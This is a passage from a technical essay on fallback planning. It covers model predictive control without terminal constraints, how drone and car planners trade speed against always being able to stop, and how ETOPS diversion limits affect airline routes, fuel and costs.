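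Dropping the constraint is also safe if every permitted state already has a fallback. In another of Grüne's examples, a number doubles at every step unless the controller pushes it back, and the controller has to keep it between −0.5 and 0.5 with as little effort as possible. Each plan lets the number drift to the edge of the range by the last step, because the effort of holding it there would come after the plan ends and so isn't counted. But the controller carries out only the first move of each plan, and the number settles at about 0.05 with five-step plans and about 0.0015 with ten-step plans. Even at the edge, the controller would have had enough force to keep the number in range.

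### Horizons worked out from costs

Most systems have no simple formula for stopping distance, so Grüne works with costs instead. Suppose that from every state, the best plan of any length costs at most $\gamma$ times the cheapest single step there. For example, if the controller can always cut the cost by 20% per step, then $\gamma$ is $1+0.8+0.64+\dots=5$. The aim is to show that the predicted cost falls at every step by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the cost of that step:

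$$V_N(x^+) \le V_N(x)-\alpha\,\ell(x,u), \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1 .$$

As before, $x^+$ is the next state and $V_\infty$ is the lowest achievable cost. Standard terminal conditions give $\alpha=1$. Any positive $\alpha$ is enough to bring the system to its target, and the actual cost of the run is then at most $V_\infty/\alpha$. Grüne's formula for the fraction is

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{(\gamma-1)^N}{\gamma^{N-1}-(\gamma-1)^{N-1}} .$$

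When $\gamma$ is 5, $\alpha$ first becomes positive at a horizon of 9 steps, where the upper bound on the run's cost is 5.2 times the optimum. The bound falls to 1.23 times the optimum at 15 steps and 1.06 times at 20. When $\gamma$ is 20, the formula gives no bound until the horizon reaches 60 steps.

This is the best horizon bound that $\gamma$ alone can give, because for any shorter horizon some system with the same $\gamma$ fails to reach its target. A particular system may need a much shorter horizon. In the example with 20% reductions, a version of the formula with a separate bound for each horizon gives $\alpha=0.36$ with a horizon of 2 steps.

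The formula assumes that the controller can always find a valid plan. *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, 2014) drops that assumption and requires the cost bound only near the target. It considers all states from which the predicted cost is at most $C$. Every step outside the neighbourhood of the target costs at least $M$, so a plan that stayed outside for too long would cost more than $C$. With a long enough horizon, the plan therefore comes close to the target, where a valid continuation exists. The predicted cost then falls, so the system stays within this set of states.

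The required horizon can be very long. If $C$ is 100 times $M$, even their sharper estimate gives a horizon of about 460 steps, or nearly four minutes for a vehicle that replans every half second. For linear systems, they prove that a finite horizon is enough for any closed, bounded region strictly inside the viability kernel, but this horizon may grow without limit as the region extends towards the kernel's edge. Close to the edge, reaching the target can add so much to the cost function that the optimal plan is to stay in place. Köhler and Allgöwer consider such horizon bounds to be often too conservative for practical use.

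### What happened when the horizon was too short

Köhler and colleagues give an example in which dropping the terminal conditions was clearly harmful. The system is a chain of masses, springs and dampers, with 12 states and one input, that comes to rest if left alone. A predictive controller without terminal conditions made it unstable when the horizon was short or the penalty on control effort was small.

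The chain is hard to control partly because a push can at first move the controlled position the wrong way. A cyclist likewise has to steer briefly left to turn right. For such systems, Köhler and colleagues cite a proof that every finite horizon fails if the controller penalizes only effort and the error in the controlled position, and the penalty on effort is too small. For the chain, they computed sufficient horizons for a range of penalties in about 12 seconds. Adding a rough terminal cost, based on 10 simulated steps, made those horizons much shorter.

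Köhler and colleagues report that when the best way to run a system is a repeating cycle, performance without terminal conditions can be arbitrarily poor, however long the horizon. One known remedy is to carry out several steps of each plan before replanning.

### Making the constraint hold through the cost

A designer can also keep the terminal set on paper and remove it only from the planning problem. Limon, Alamo and colleagues (2006), in *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint*, start with an ordinary terminal set and terminal cost. Let $\beta$ be the terminal cost on the edge of the set, and let $m$ be the least that a step can cost outside it. They prove that if the best plan does not end in the set, it never enters the set on the way either. All $N$ steps then cost at least $m$ each, and the final state costs more than $\beta$. So if the best plan costs no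 more than

$$N m+\beta ,$$

it must end in the terminal set, although no constraint requires it to. The controller can check this for its current state by comparing the cost of its plan with this number.

The check may cover only a few states, so the designer multiplies the terminal cost by a weight $\lambda$, which raises the limit to $Nm+\lambda\beta$. Suppose $N$ is 10, $m$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 5, and some plan costs 40 along the way and ends inside the set with a terminal cost of 3. Without the weight, the plan costs 43 and the limit is 15. With a weight of 15, the cost and the limit are both 85, so the guarantee covers the starting state. A large enough weight extends the guarantee to any state from which a plan can reach the interior of the terminal set. These states make up almost the whole feasible region of the ordinary controller.

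Weighting the final state more heavily worsens performance. In the example, the controller counts that state 15 times as heavily as it should, so it will accept poor performance along the way to improve it. To limit this effect, Limon and colleagues lower the weight step by step as the run proceeds. In *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability*, Schulze Darup and Cannon instead use a terminal set and terminal cost to compute how long the horizon must be for a controller that has neither.

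Magni and colleagues first proposed a method for designers who have a fallback controller but no terminal set. The controller plans $N$ steps freely, then simulates the fallback for another $M$ steps and adds the cost of those steps to the plan's total. It rejects the plan if the simulated fallback breaks a constraint, so the designer doesn't have to find a set that the fallback never leaves. Köhler and Allgöwer prove that the method works for a chosen region of starting states if $N$ is large enough. The $N$ they require is typically much smaller than for a controller with no terminal conditions.

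*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) also does without the fallback controller. Its controller optimizes all $N+M$ steps but multiplies the cost of the last $M$ by $\lambda$. In a neighbourhood of the target, an $M$-step controller has to work by itself, with some positive $\alpha$. If $\lambda$ is at least $1/\alpha$, the weighted tail meets the usual condition on a terminal cost there. The argument of Limon and colleagues then certifies every state whose predicted cost is at most $Nm+\lambda\beta$, where $\beta$ is now the unweighted tail cost on the edge of the neighbourhood.

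Perez and colleagues test this on a system with two states, one of which doubles at every step unless the controller counteracts it. They use 10 ordinary steps and a tail of 6. They raise the weight from 1.31, the smallest permitted value, to 10,000, and the certified region grows with each increase. But it always stays inside the feasible region of an ordinary controller with the same 10 steps and the neighbourhood as its terminal set, so raising the weight recovers states that the constraint would have allowed anyway.

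They also prove that the run's cost is at most $\lambda$ times the lowest achievable cost. At the smallest weight, this keeps the controller within 31% of the optimum, but at a weight of 10,000 the bound is practically useless. The real loss may be far smaller, since the bound describes the worst case and the example compares regions, not costs.

### Soft constraints and Mayne's defence

In process control, designers usually make limits on the state soft, which means the controller can break them but is penalized for it. Limits on the inputs stay hard, because a valve can't open past its maximum. Mayne explains that with hard state limits, an event the model left out can leave the controller without a valid plan, and the plant then needs a separate recovery mechanism. If all the state limits are soft, a plan always exists.

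However, a controller with soft limits can return a plan even when there is no safe fallback. If the wall is a soft limit, the controller still returns a plan for a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the wall. With a steep enough penalty and a long enough horizon, the plan is to brake fully, but the vehicle still hits the wall at 13 m/s. Soft limits suit a tank that may run slightly too warm for a minute, but not a vehicle that must avoid a wall.

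Designers also soften limits when disturbances have no upper bound, since no controller can then guarantee a hard limit. They may require the limit to hold on average, or with a probability of, say, 99% at each step. At 99%, a controller that replans twice a second could break the limit about 72 times an hour.

Engineers who prefer long horizons sometimes point out that industry manages without terminal constraints. Mayne replies that industry avoids hard state limits of every kind, and he argues that it makes no sense to drop the terminal constraint while keeping the others. He also cites his earlier proof that a controller with hard state limits can be recursively feasible only if it has a terminal constraint, explicit or implicit, based on a set in which the system can stay.

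The vehicle with a 3-second horizon supports his first argument, because it has a hard limit at the wall but no terminal constraint, and it crashes. The second argument depends on how broadly one reads "implicit". At 20 m/s and 210 metres from the wall, the vehicle with a 10.5-second horizon may plan to hold its speed until it reaches the wall. This plan is valid even though it ends in a state from which the vehicle can't avoid a crash. But the vehicle carries out only the first half second of the plan, which leaves it 200 metres from the wall when it needs 100 to stop. The long horizon therefore ensures that the vehicle can still stop after the segment it carries out, even if it couldn't stop after completing the whole plan.

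### What the controller has ready if planning fails

That difference matters when the next round of planning fails. With a terminal constraint, the controller can finish its old plan and switch to the fallback. In the example just given, the vehicle could still stop, but its controller hasn't computed how, and its only plan is to drive into the wall in 10 seconds. If its computer freezes and the vehicle keeps following that plan, it will crash.

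The weighted terminal cost avoids this problem for the states it covers, because the best plan from those states ends in the terminal set. Limon and colleagues also give a version for solvers that can't find the best plan in time. The controller keeps the old plan up to the last state inside the terminal set and completes it with fallback steps. It replaces this plan only if the solver finds one with a lower cost.

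| Method | What the designer has to supply | What the controller holds if planning fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal constraint | Terminal set and fallback controller | A plan that ends safely |
| Weighted terminal cost | The same, plus a weight | A plan that ends safely, from the states the guarantee covers |
| Weighted tail | A weight, and a region near the target where short plans work | A plan that reaches that region, where the controller must plan again |
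| Long horizon | Proof that the horizon is long enough | A valid plan that may end in an unrecoverable state |
| Soft constraints | Penalties | A plan that may break the limits |

The weighted cost and the weighted tail keep the constraint in implicit form but reduce performance somewhat. A horizon that is provably long enough keeps recursive feasibility but may leave the controller without a ready fallback. With soft limits, or a horizon that nobody has shown to be long enough, the designer gives up the guarantee.

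The last case may be common in robotics. Köhler and colleagues write that engineers lack tools to check the required conditions automatically for nonlinear systems with many states, and that engineers have so far used the theory mainly to design controllers for wheeled vehicles and similar systems. For many other robots, engineers probably rely on tests to judge whether the horizon is long enough.

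## What always being able to stop costs in speed

A robot whose fallback is to stop has the same kind of speed limit as the driver on the bend. Experiments with drones and cars show how close a planner can get to that limit, and what happens when a planner doesn't account for it.

### The limit set by sensor range

Let $d$ be the distance the robot can see, $a$ its braking deceleration, and $t$ its reaction time, which runs from the moment an obstacle comes into view until the brakes act. At speed $v$ the robot covers $vt$ before it starts braking and $v^2/(2a)$ while it brakes. It can stop within the space it sees if

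$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\max}=\sqrt{a^2t^2+2ad}-at .$$

With a range of 10 metres, braking of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the speed limit is 9.0 m/s. At that speed, the robot travels 1.8 metres before it starts braking and 8.2 metres while braking.

| Change to the robot | Speed limit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.0 m/s |
| Range doubled to 20 m | 13.2 m/s |
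| Braking doubled to 10 m/s² | 12.3 m/s |
| Reaction time halved to 0.1 s | 9.5 m/s |
| Reaction time raised to 1 s | 6.2 m/s |

Doubling the range raises the speed limit by less than half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A faster computer helps even less here, since even a robot that reacted instantly could go no faster than 10 m/s.

The formula assumes that the hidden obstacle stands still. If a person might run towards the robot at 2 m/s, the robot has to stop before they meet, and the limit falls from 9.0 to 7.2 m/s.

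### How the FASTER drone planner uses unknown space

Many planners stay well below this limit. The simplest safe method is to keep the whole plan inside space that the sensors have shown to be empty, and to end it at a standstill. But planning that stop can make the robot slow down earlier than it needs to. Suppose a robot with the same brakes is moving at 5 m/s with 10 metres clear ahead. It could hold its speed for 7.5 metres and brake hard over the last 2.5. A planner that favours smooth motion may instead brake gently over the full 10 metres. The robot will then have slowed down by the next round of planning, even if the space beyond turns out to be empty.

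Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *FASTER*, avoid this by making two plans in every round:

1. The planner picks a starting point a little way ahead on the path the drone is already following, so that it can finish computing before the drone gets there.
2. It plans an optimistic path from that point towards the goal. This path avoids known obstacles but may cross unknown space.
3. It finds where the optimistic path enters unknown space, and works back to the last point from which the drone could still stop before getting there. The test is whether $v^2/(2a)$ is less than the remaining distance, applied separately to each horizontal direction.
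4. From this branching point it plans a safe path, which stays in known free space and ends at a standstill.
5. The drone commits to the optimistic path as far as the branching point, followed by the safe path.

Normally a new plan is ready before the drone reaches the branching point, so the drone flies only the part that the two paths share. If the planner can't find one of the two paths, runs out of time, or finds that the shared part touches unknown space, the drone keeps following the plan it last committed to, as in the fail-safe planning described earlier. This guarantees recursive feasibility if the map is accurate and nothing moves.

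If the branching point is too close to unknown space, the planner may find no safe path from it, but if the point is too close to the start, the drone may reach it before the next plan is ready and begin to brake.

Tordesillas and colleagues simulated a single round of planning for a drone approaching a corner at 4.8 m/s. FASTER reached 6.02 m/s on the shared part, while a planner confined to known space reached 5.06 m/s. Both planners could always stop, and they had the same map and brakes. The second planner was slower because having to stop at the end of its plan also limited its speed on the part it was about to fly. FASTER still has to obey the stopping condition at the branching point, so it gets closer to the sensor-range limit without exceeding it.

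Whole flights showed larger gains. In ten simulated forests, FASTER took 29.2 seconds on average, compared with 61.2 for the group's earlier planner, which stayed in known space. FASTER also divides its paths into timed pieces more efficiently, so the second plan explains only some of that difference.

In another test, the drone committed to the whole optimistic path and had no safe one. The course had an obstacle hidden behind a corner, and the drone flew it five times at each speed setting. With a top speed of 4 m/s, it completed all five runs. At 6 m/s it completed two, and at 8 m/s none, because it saw the obstacle too late to replan. With the safe path, it completed all 15 runs.

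Five successful runs at 4 m/s are weak evidence that the safe path is unnecessary at that speed. In *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several widely used planners that rely on fast replanning did well at 1 m/s but succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs at 4 m/s. Some of those failures may have had other causes, but clearly no single speed exists below which every drone can fly without a fallback.

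### Faster drones with more fallbacks

Later drones fly much faster and still keep a backup plan. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025) describes SUPER, a small drone that flew at more than 20 m/s in real tests. Its failure rate was 35.9 times lower than that of the planners it was compared with, and it flew faster. A drone that could detect obstacles only 10 metres ahead and took 0.2 seconds to react would have to brake at 33 m/s², more than three times the acceleration of gravity, to stop in time from 20 m/s. SUPER carries a laser scanner with a much longer range.

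FASTER and SUPER assume that free space stays free, which isn't true if people or vehicles are moving. *DYNUS* (Kondo, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes up to 15 safe branches along the optimistic path. If a moving obstacle blocks the committed branch, the drone switches to the next one. If that is blocked too, it computes an emergency path from where it is, and if it finds none, it stops and hovers.

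The extra branches didn't make the drone slow. In a simulated forest with a speed limit of 10 m/s, DYNUS covered about 105 metres in 15.3 seconds, while FASTER took 20.4. Both completed all ten runs. Computing the 15 branches took 1.8 milliseconds in total, compared with 17.4 for FASTER's single safe path. But DYNUS had a laser scanner as well as a depth camera, while FASTER had only the camera, so better sensing may account for part of the gain. EGO-Swarm, which relies on fast replanning, completed only one run in ten at this speed.

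SUPER also completed only one run in ten, despite its backup plan. In slower runs in the same forest, it often crashed into the lower parts of obstacles, which its laser scanner couldn't detect. *FLAP* (2026) reports that tilting forward to fly fast can point a drone's sensor below the direction of flight. When SUPER tilted this way, its intended path lay mostly outside the sensor's view, which probably kept it from finding a backup path. The $d$ in the formula is therefore the distance the robot can see along its path, which may be much shorter than the range of its sensor.

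### Contingency MPC and the shared first move

FASTER computes its safe path after its optimistic one. Contingency MPC, which the first section introduced, computes both plans together, so that the emergency plan can influence the very next move. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* gives the problem as

$$\min \sum_{k=0}^{N}\Big[(1-P)\,j(x^n_k,u^n_k)+P\,j(x^c_k,u^c_k)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad u^n_0=u^c_0 ,$$

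where $n$ marks the normal plan, $c$ marks the emergency plan and $j$ is the cost of a step. Each plan has its own model and constraints. On a snowy road, for example, the normal plan can assume snow while the emergency plan assumes ice.

The weight $P$, between 0 and 1, sets how much priority the controller gives to a smooth emergency manoeuvre. Even when $P$ is zero, the emergency plan must satisfy its constraints, so a wrong estimate of the danger can make the ride worse but doesn't remove the fallback.

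A small example shows how the weight affects the next move. A point moves forward for ten steps towards a hurdle, which may rise to a height of 1 before the point arrives. Each upward move costs its square. A controller that plans for the worst case climbs 0.1 at every step. In contingency MPC, only the first move $u_0$ appears in both plans, and the emergency plan spreads the rest of the climb over nine equal moves $u$. Minimizing $u_0^2+9Pu^2$ subject to $u_0+9u=1$ gives

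$$u_0=\frac{P}{P+9}.$$

If $P$ is 25%, the first move is 0.027, about a quarter of the worst-case move. If $P$ is zero, the point doesn't climb until the hurdle starts to rise or until the last moment it can still escape.

A weight of about 25% gave the lowest average cost in repeated simulations where the hurdle had a 10% chance of rising at each step. The hurdle rises in about 65% of such runs, so the best weight doesn't equal the probability of the emergency.

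The same paper tested the method on a two-tonne automated car driving at 12 m/s past a parked car whose door might open. The controller's model allowed for the door to extend 1 metre into the lane and open at 2 m/s. With $P$ at 25%, the loss in path following was about 11 centimetres, the distance the car had moved from the centre of its lane by the time the door began to open. The car then steered around the door. With $P$ at zero, the car stayed on its intended path until the door moved. It still avoided the door, but it had to turn the wheel as fast as the controller allowed.

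The fallback did not slow the car, partly because the controller could only steer and a separate program set the speed. Swerving at 12 m/s also takes less road than stopping. At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², a car moves 1 metre to the side in about 0.63 seconds and covers 7.6 metres of road, though a real swerve takes somewhat longer because the steering force has to build up. Braking to a halt at 5 m/s² takes 14.4 metres. Swerving distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car with room beside it can keep a fallback at higher speeds than one that can only brake.

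The test was also favourable because the controller was given the door's position in advance and had only one hazard to consider. If the door could open instantly, the car would have to clear the door's full width on every pass.

Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, drove a car through a left turn at 5 m/s in tests on snow and on ice. An ordinary predictive controller followed the centre of the lane and slid off the road when the turn was icy. Contingency MPC, which planned for both surfaces, moved wide and turned in early in case there was ice. This detour was unnecessary on snow. On ice, the car still drifted 20 centimetres past the edge of the road because the controller's simplified tyre model sometimes predicted more grip than the ice could provide. Alsterda and colleagues note that slowing down may have been the simplest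 solution. Planning for both surfaces also raised the average computing time from 4.5 to 11 milliseconds.

### Fail-safe manoeuvres on the road

A car often has to slow down to be able to stop within the road it can see. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 15 m/s approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car brakes at 5 m/s² and replans every 0.2 seconds. By the formula, it needs to see 25.5 metres of road to drive at 15 m/s, and it can cross the crest at no more than about 11.3 m/s. Over 100 metres, the lower speed adds about 2 seconds.

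One study compared three versions of the same planner as the car approached a crest that hid the road beyond. The first ignored hidden traffic, kept close to 15 m/s and couldn't stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. The second had an added safety check, which changed nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, even when the road was empty. The car then accelerated sharply until the check intervened again. The third required a fallback while choosing its path, so it slowed down early and never needed the emergency brake on an empty road.

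At intersections with blocked views, the choice of planner can change the crossing time by several seconds. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a planner that keeps both an efficient path and a fallback. With this planner, the car crossed in 12.5 seconds, averaging 4.68 m/s. Two other planners took about 17.9 and 16.4 seconds, averaging 3.11 and 3.53 m/s, because they braked more than necessary. All three were designed to be cautious, so these figures show how much time a better planner can save but don't measure how much time the fallback still adds.

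A road can also carry fewer cars under a strict following rule than under a looser one, like the two in the Highway Code. Take a lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 30 m/s, with the same brakes and reaction time as Nyberg's car. If each car must be able to stop within the gap ahead, the gaps are 96 metres and the lane carries about 1,070 cars an hour. If each car may assume that the one in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², a gap of 40 metres is enough and the lane carries about 2,410 cars an hour.

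Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a widely used set of mathematical driving rules, calculates following distances from assumptions of this kind. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), a paper on air-taxi routes, notes that such a rule formally guarantees safety but not traffic flow.

Using the fallback can also hold up traffic. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a system that coordinates automated vehicles and stops them all if they are too close for any forward path to resolve the conflict. Stopping prevented many collisions but left some vehicles deadlocked or stalled, because they couldn't reverse. Zheng and colleagues add that a fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision when other drivers break the rules.

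However, a car doesn't have to stop every time its planner fails. When the main planner is late, the car in *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) can follow a simpler safe path from the current round, continue along a safe part of the previous plan, or halt.

### Applying the fallback only to the committed part

In the faster designs, the fallback has to start where the part the vehicle is about to carry out ends, and the rest of the main plan can be optimistic. A method called gatekeeper does this for any main plan and backup. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) explains that gatekeeper checks paths that follow the main plan until some switching time and then follow the backup. Gatekeeper commits to the safe path with the latest switching time. If it finds no safe path, it keeps its previous commitment,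 as FASTER does.

The vehicle follows its main plan until it switches to the backup, so *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) counts no performance loss before the switch. If the vehicle finds a new safe path in every round before the switching time, it never uses the backup and loses no speed to it.

A robot can also travel faster if it commits to shorter segments. If it can't change course until its current segment ends, it has to count that time as part of its reaction time. For the robot with 10 metres of view, committing for 2 seconds instead of 0.2 lowers its speed limit from 9.0 to 4.1 m/s.

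## How diversion rules lengthen air routes and add fuel

An airliner over the ocean can't stop, so its fallback is to fly to an airport. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limit how far away that airport may be. They state the limit as a diversion time, which is the flying time to the nearest usable airport. For a twin-engine aircraft, that means the time on one engine. A twin flying beyond the basic limit of 60 minutes needs a special approval called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

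### Circles around airports

*ETOPS & EDTO Part 2* (Fortunato, 2025) describes how an airline applies the time limit when planning a route. The airline lists the usable airports near the route. Each must be open and have a suitable runway, weather reports, a navigation aid and a fire service. The airline then draws a circle around each airport, with a radius equal to the distance the aircraft covers within the time limit on one engine in still air. At 425 knots, a 180-minute limit gives a radius of 1,275 nautical miles (nm). Every point of the planned route must lie inside at least one circle.

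Suppose two cities are 1,600 nm apart on a flat map, and the only other airport is on an island 300 nm north of the midpoint. Under a 60-minute limit, an aircraft that flies at 430 knots on one engine must stay within 430 nm of an airport. Circles of that radius around the two cities don't meet, so the aircraft has to pass through the island's circle. That circle overlaps each city's circle in a sliver, and the shortest legal route bends north to pass through the southern tip of both slivers. It is about 1,626 nm long, or 1.6% longer than the direct route.

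| Radius of the circles | Shortest legal route | Extra distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 nm | None | |
| 428 nm | 1,638 nm | 2.4% |
| 430 nm | 1,626 nm | 1.6% |
| 440 nm | 1,606 nm | 0.4% |
| 860 nm | 1,600 nm | None |

The direct route becomes legal at a radius of about 456 nm. As the radius shrinks, the detour grows to 3.4% at about 427 nm, where the circles only just touch. Below that, no legal route exists. The difference between needing no detour and having no legal route is less than 30 nm, or about four minutes of flying on one engine. A slower aircraft that flew at only 400 knots on one engine could not fly between these cities under the 60-minute limit.

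Fog that closed the island would also keep the aircraft with 430 nm circles on the ground. Under a 120-minute limit, its circles would reach 860 nm, so the circles around the two cities would overlap and the direct route would stay legal without the island.

Detours can be much longer on real routes. Fortunato (2025), in *ETOPS & EDTO Part 1*, uses the route from Mauritius to Perth as an example, with Malé and Jakarta as the only other airports. The direct distance is about 3,180 nm. At 425 knots, a 240-minute limit lets the aircraft fly up to 1,700 nm from an airport, so circles of that radius around Mauritius and Perth cover the direct route. A 180-minute limit leaves a gap of about 630 nm between the two circles, so the aircraft has to go north through the circles around Malé and Jakarta. The shortest legal route is then about 3,690 nm, which is 16% longer and adds more than an hour.

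If the airline could also divert to the Cocos Islands, between Mauritius and Jakarta, nearly all of this detour would disappear. The shortest route under the 180-minute limit would be only about 10 nm longer than the direct one. The length of the detour therefore depends heavily on whether someone keeps remote airports open. The FAA (2007) noted that the US military had abandoned long-standing diversion airports such as Adak, in the Aleutian Islands, and Wake Island. The FAA also included no cost for fire services at diversion airports, because airlines don't normally pay for them. One airline, Omni International, warned that it might have to start paying, since few towns would want to buy fire engines in case an airliner diverted there.

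### What longer limits saved

In February 1985, the American airline TWA flew a twin-engine Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under a 75-minute diversion limit. DeSantis (2013) reports in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* that the route was 76 nautical miles shorter than the 60-minute limit would have allowed, saving about ten minutes. The flight still took 20 to 30 minutes longer than it would have on the direct route.

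Norris (1998) describes Boeing's proposal to raise the diversion limit on the North Pacific from 180 to 207 minutes. In good weather, the best route was legal even under a 120-minute limit. When storms or volcanic ash closed the northern airports, airlines had to plan longer southerly routes, where they could divert only to airports such as Midway. Boeing estimated that the higher limit would save 20 to 30 minutes of flight time on those days.

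Each further extension of the limit helps fewer routes. Air New Zealand could already fly from Los Angeles to Auckland under a 180-minute limit, and DeSantis reports that a 240-minute limit made the path only slightly more direct. The longest limits matter mainly where airports are very far apart. According to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011), 330-minute approval let airlines take the shortest path over the North Pole, across the South Pacific, and between Australia and either southern Africa or South America. *The New FAA ETOPS Rule* (Ekstrand, Pandey and Spenser, 2007) estimates that a limit of around 330 minutes would allow the best route between any two points on earth. The rule should therefore add almost no distance for an aircraft with that approval, as long as the diversion airports are open.

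Airlines gained more from the choice of aircraft than from shorter routes. On the Paris flight, a route 76 nautical miles shorter saved the 767 about 1,600 pounds of fuel. The 767 burned about 10,000 pounds an hour, while the three-engine L-1011 that usually flew the route burned about 17,000, a difference of about 46,000 pounds over the whole flight. However, the L-1011 was also a larger aircraft.

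DeSantis also gives costs for a flight from St. Louis to Paris. A full four-engine Boeing 747 cost $56,000 for 370 passengers, or about $151 each, while a full twin-engine 767 cost $30,000 for 190 passengers, or slightly more per passenger at about $158. But an airline with only 190 passengers could make the trip in a 767 for little more than half the money, so it could offer direct flights between smaller cities. By late 1991, US airlines were making more Atlantic crossings with twin-engine aircraft than with aircraft that had three or more engines.

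### The costs in the FAA's 2007 rule

In 2007 the FAA allowed twin-engine aircraft to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport in more parts of the world. It also applied diversion rules for the first time to passenger aircraft with three or four engines, on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport. It estimated the total cost over 16 years at $20.9 million in its summary and $20.2 million in its detailed analysis. Manufacturers would bear nearly $18 million of that, mostly for design, testing and reporting. The main airlines' share was about $1.9 million. Smaller commuter and charter operators would spend about $0.4 million on extra flying time to stay within 180 minutes.

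The estimate assumes that one airline with four-engine aircraft would take longer routes across the South Pacific rather than meet the new conditions. A detour can be cheaper than new equipment and training for an airline that seldom flies so far from an airport. The FAA put the price of a satellite telephone system at $223,000 per aircraft and extra fire suppression for the cargo hold at about $76,000.

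These figures leave out any savings from shorter routes. The FAA counted such savings in its first proposal, but airlines and manufacturers pointed out that the old rules had never kept aircraft with more than two engines within 180 minutes of an airport. The FAA agreed and removed the savings, noting only that operators of twin-engine aircraft might save some fuel. The $20 million is therefore the cost of complying with the rule and a poor measure of the cost of diversion limits as a whole.

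The FAA forecast 220 to 300 diversions from extended flights, giving the period as 16 years in one passage and 10 in another. It did not require every measure that might have made these diversions safer. It exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of the rule, and it dropped a special maintenance programme for passenger aircraft with more than two engines. In both cases it judged that the safety gain could not justify the cost, applying the break-even condition from the first section without exact numbers.

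### Fuel for a diversion that seldom happens

An extended flight also needs enough fuel to reach a diversion airport from the worst point on its route. Ekstrand and colleagues list three emergencies the airline must plan for: a loss of cabin pressure, an engine failure, and both at once. Loss of pressure usually determines how much fuel is required, because the aircraft must descend to an altitude where people can breathe, and jet engines burn more fuel there. The aircraft also needs fuel to circle for 15 minutes before landing and to allow for ice and errors in the wind forecast.

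The airline compares this amount with the fuel the flight would carry anyway and loads whichever is larger. Fortunato notes that the ordinary fuel is very often, but not always, enough.

Suppose an aircraft burns 6 tonnes of fuel an hour at its normal altitude and 8 tonnes an hour lower down, and carries an ordinary reserve of 4 tonnes. At the worst point of a 10-hour flight, it is three hours from a diversion airport. Flying there at the lower altitude would take 26 tonnes, including 2 tonnes for circling and other allowances. If the worst point comes after six hours, the aircraft still has 28 tonnes, including its reserve, and needs no extra fuel. If it comes after seven hours, the aircraft has 22 tonnes left and needs another 4.

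The aircraft burns part of that extra fuel just to carry it. A long-range airliner burns roughly 3% of its weight in fuel every hour, and any extra weight raises consumption at about the same rate. Of an extra load $m_0$, the amount left after $t$ hours is therefore about

$$m(t)=m_0\,e^{-0.03t}.$$

To have 4 tonnes of fuel to spare after seven hours, the aircraft has to take off with an extra 4.94 tonnes. If nothing goes wrong, it lands with 3.66 tonnes of the extra fuel, having burned the other 1.28 tonnes just to carry the added weight. On a flight near its maximum weight, the airline may also have to leave passengers or cargo behind.

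The fallback is rarely needed. Boeing's *Extended Range Operations* (2006) covers 802,200 extended flights by its 777 aircraft from June 1995 to March 2006. Airlines reported 31 events in the part of the flight far from an airport, or one in about 26,000 flights. Seven of them were engine shutdowns. Most flights need no extra fuel, so the fleet burns much less for each of these events than the roughly 33,000 tonnes it would burn if every flight used 1.28 tonnes to carry extra fuel. The count also leaves out many diversions. Boeing estimates that about 90% of diversions have causes such as bad weather or a sick passenger, and that airlines don't report most of these. Those flights need the airport, but they can usually stay high and so don't need the fuel for a long flight at low altitude.

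Better information can reduce the fuel reserve. Ekstrand and colleagues report that the 2007 rule slightly reduced it for twin-engine aircraft because two decades of flights had shown that the old figure was too cautious. Operators also don't have to carry the extra 5% the FAA requires for wind errors if they use a wind model it accepts.

Airlines can reduce another reserve by replanning in flight, called re-dispatch. Suppose the rules require spare fuel for 10% of the flying time. The 10-hour flight then needs an extra hour's fuel, or 6 tonnes. Instead, the airline can first plan the flight to a nearer airport, eight and a half hours away. After eight hours the crew checks the fuel. If enough remains for the last two hours plus 10%, the flight continues to its intended destination. Otherwise it lands at the nearer airport. The aircraft needs only 12 minutes of spare fuel on top of the 10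 hours, which saves 4.8 tonnes at take-off. This smaller fuel load is also more than enough to reach the nearer airport with 10% to spare.

The flight still has a fallback throughout, but on some days the crew will have to make an extra stop. Re-dispatch lowers the ordinary fuel load but not the fuel needed for an emergency diversion, so the diversion is more likely to determine how much fuel the flight must carry.

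### Longer diversions in exchange for reliable engines

The FAA set the 60-minute limit in 1953, when aircraft piston engines failed about once every 4,000 hours. If each engine fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and a diversion takes $t$ hours, the chance per flying hour that one engine of a twin fails and the other then fails independently before landing is about

$$2\lambda \times \lambda t = 2\lambda^2 t .$$

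With a one-hour diversion, this gives one double failure every 8 million hours, the figure DeSantis reports for piston engines. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would have one double failure every 16 years. Because the failure rate is squared, engines five times as reliable allow a diversion 25 times as long at the same risk. The table applies the formula to later limits, for a fleet of the same size whose aircraft are always at their maximum distance from an airport.

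| Limit | Introduced | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours | Years between independent double failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
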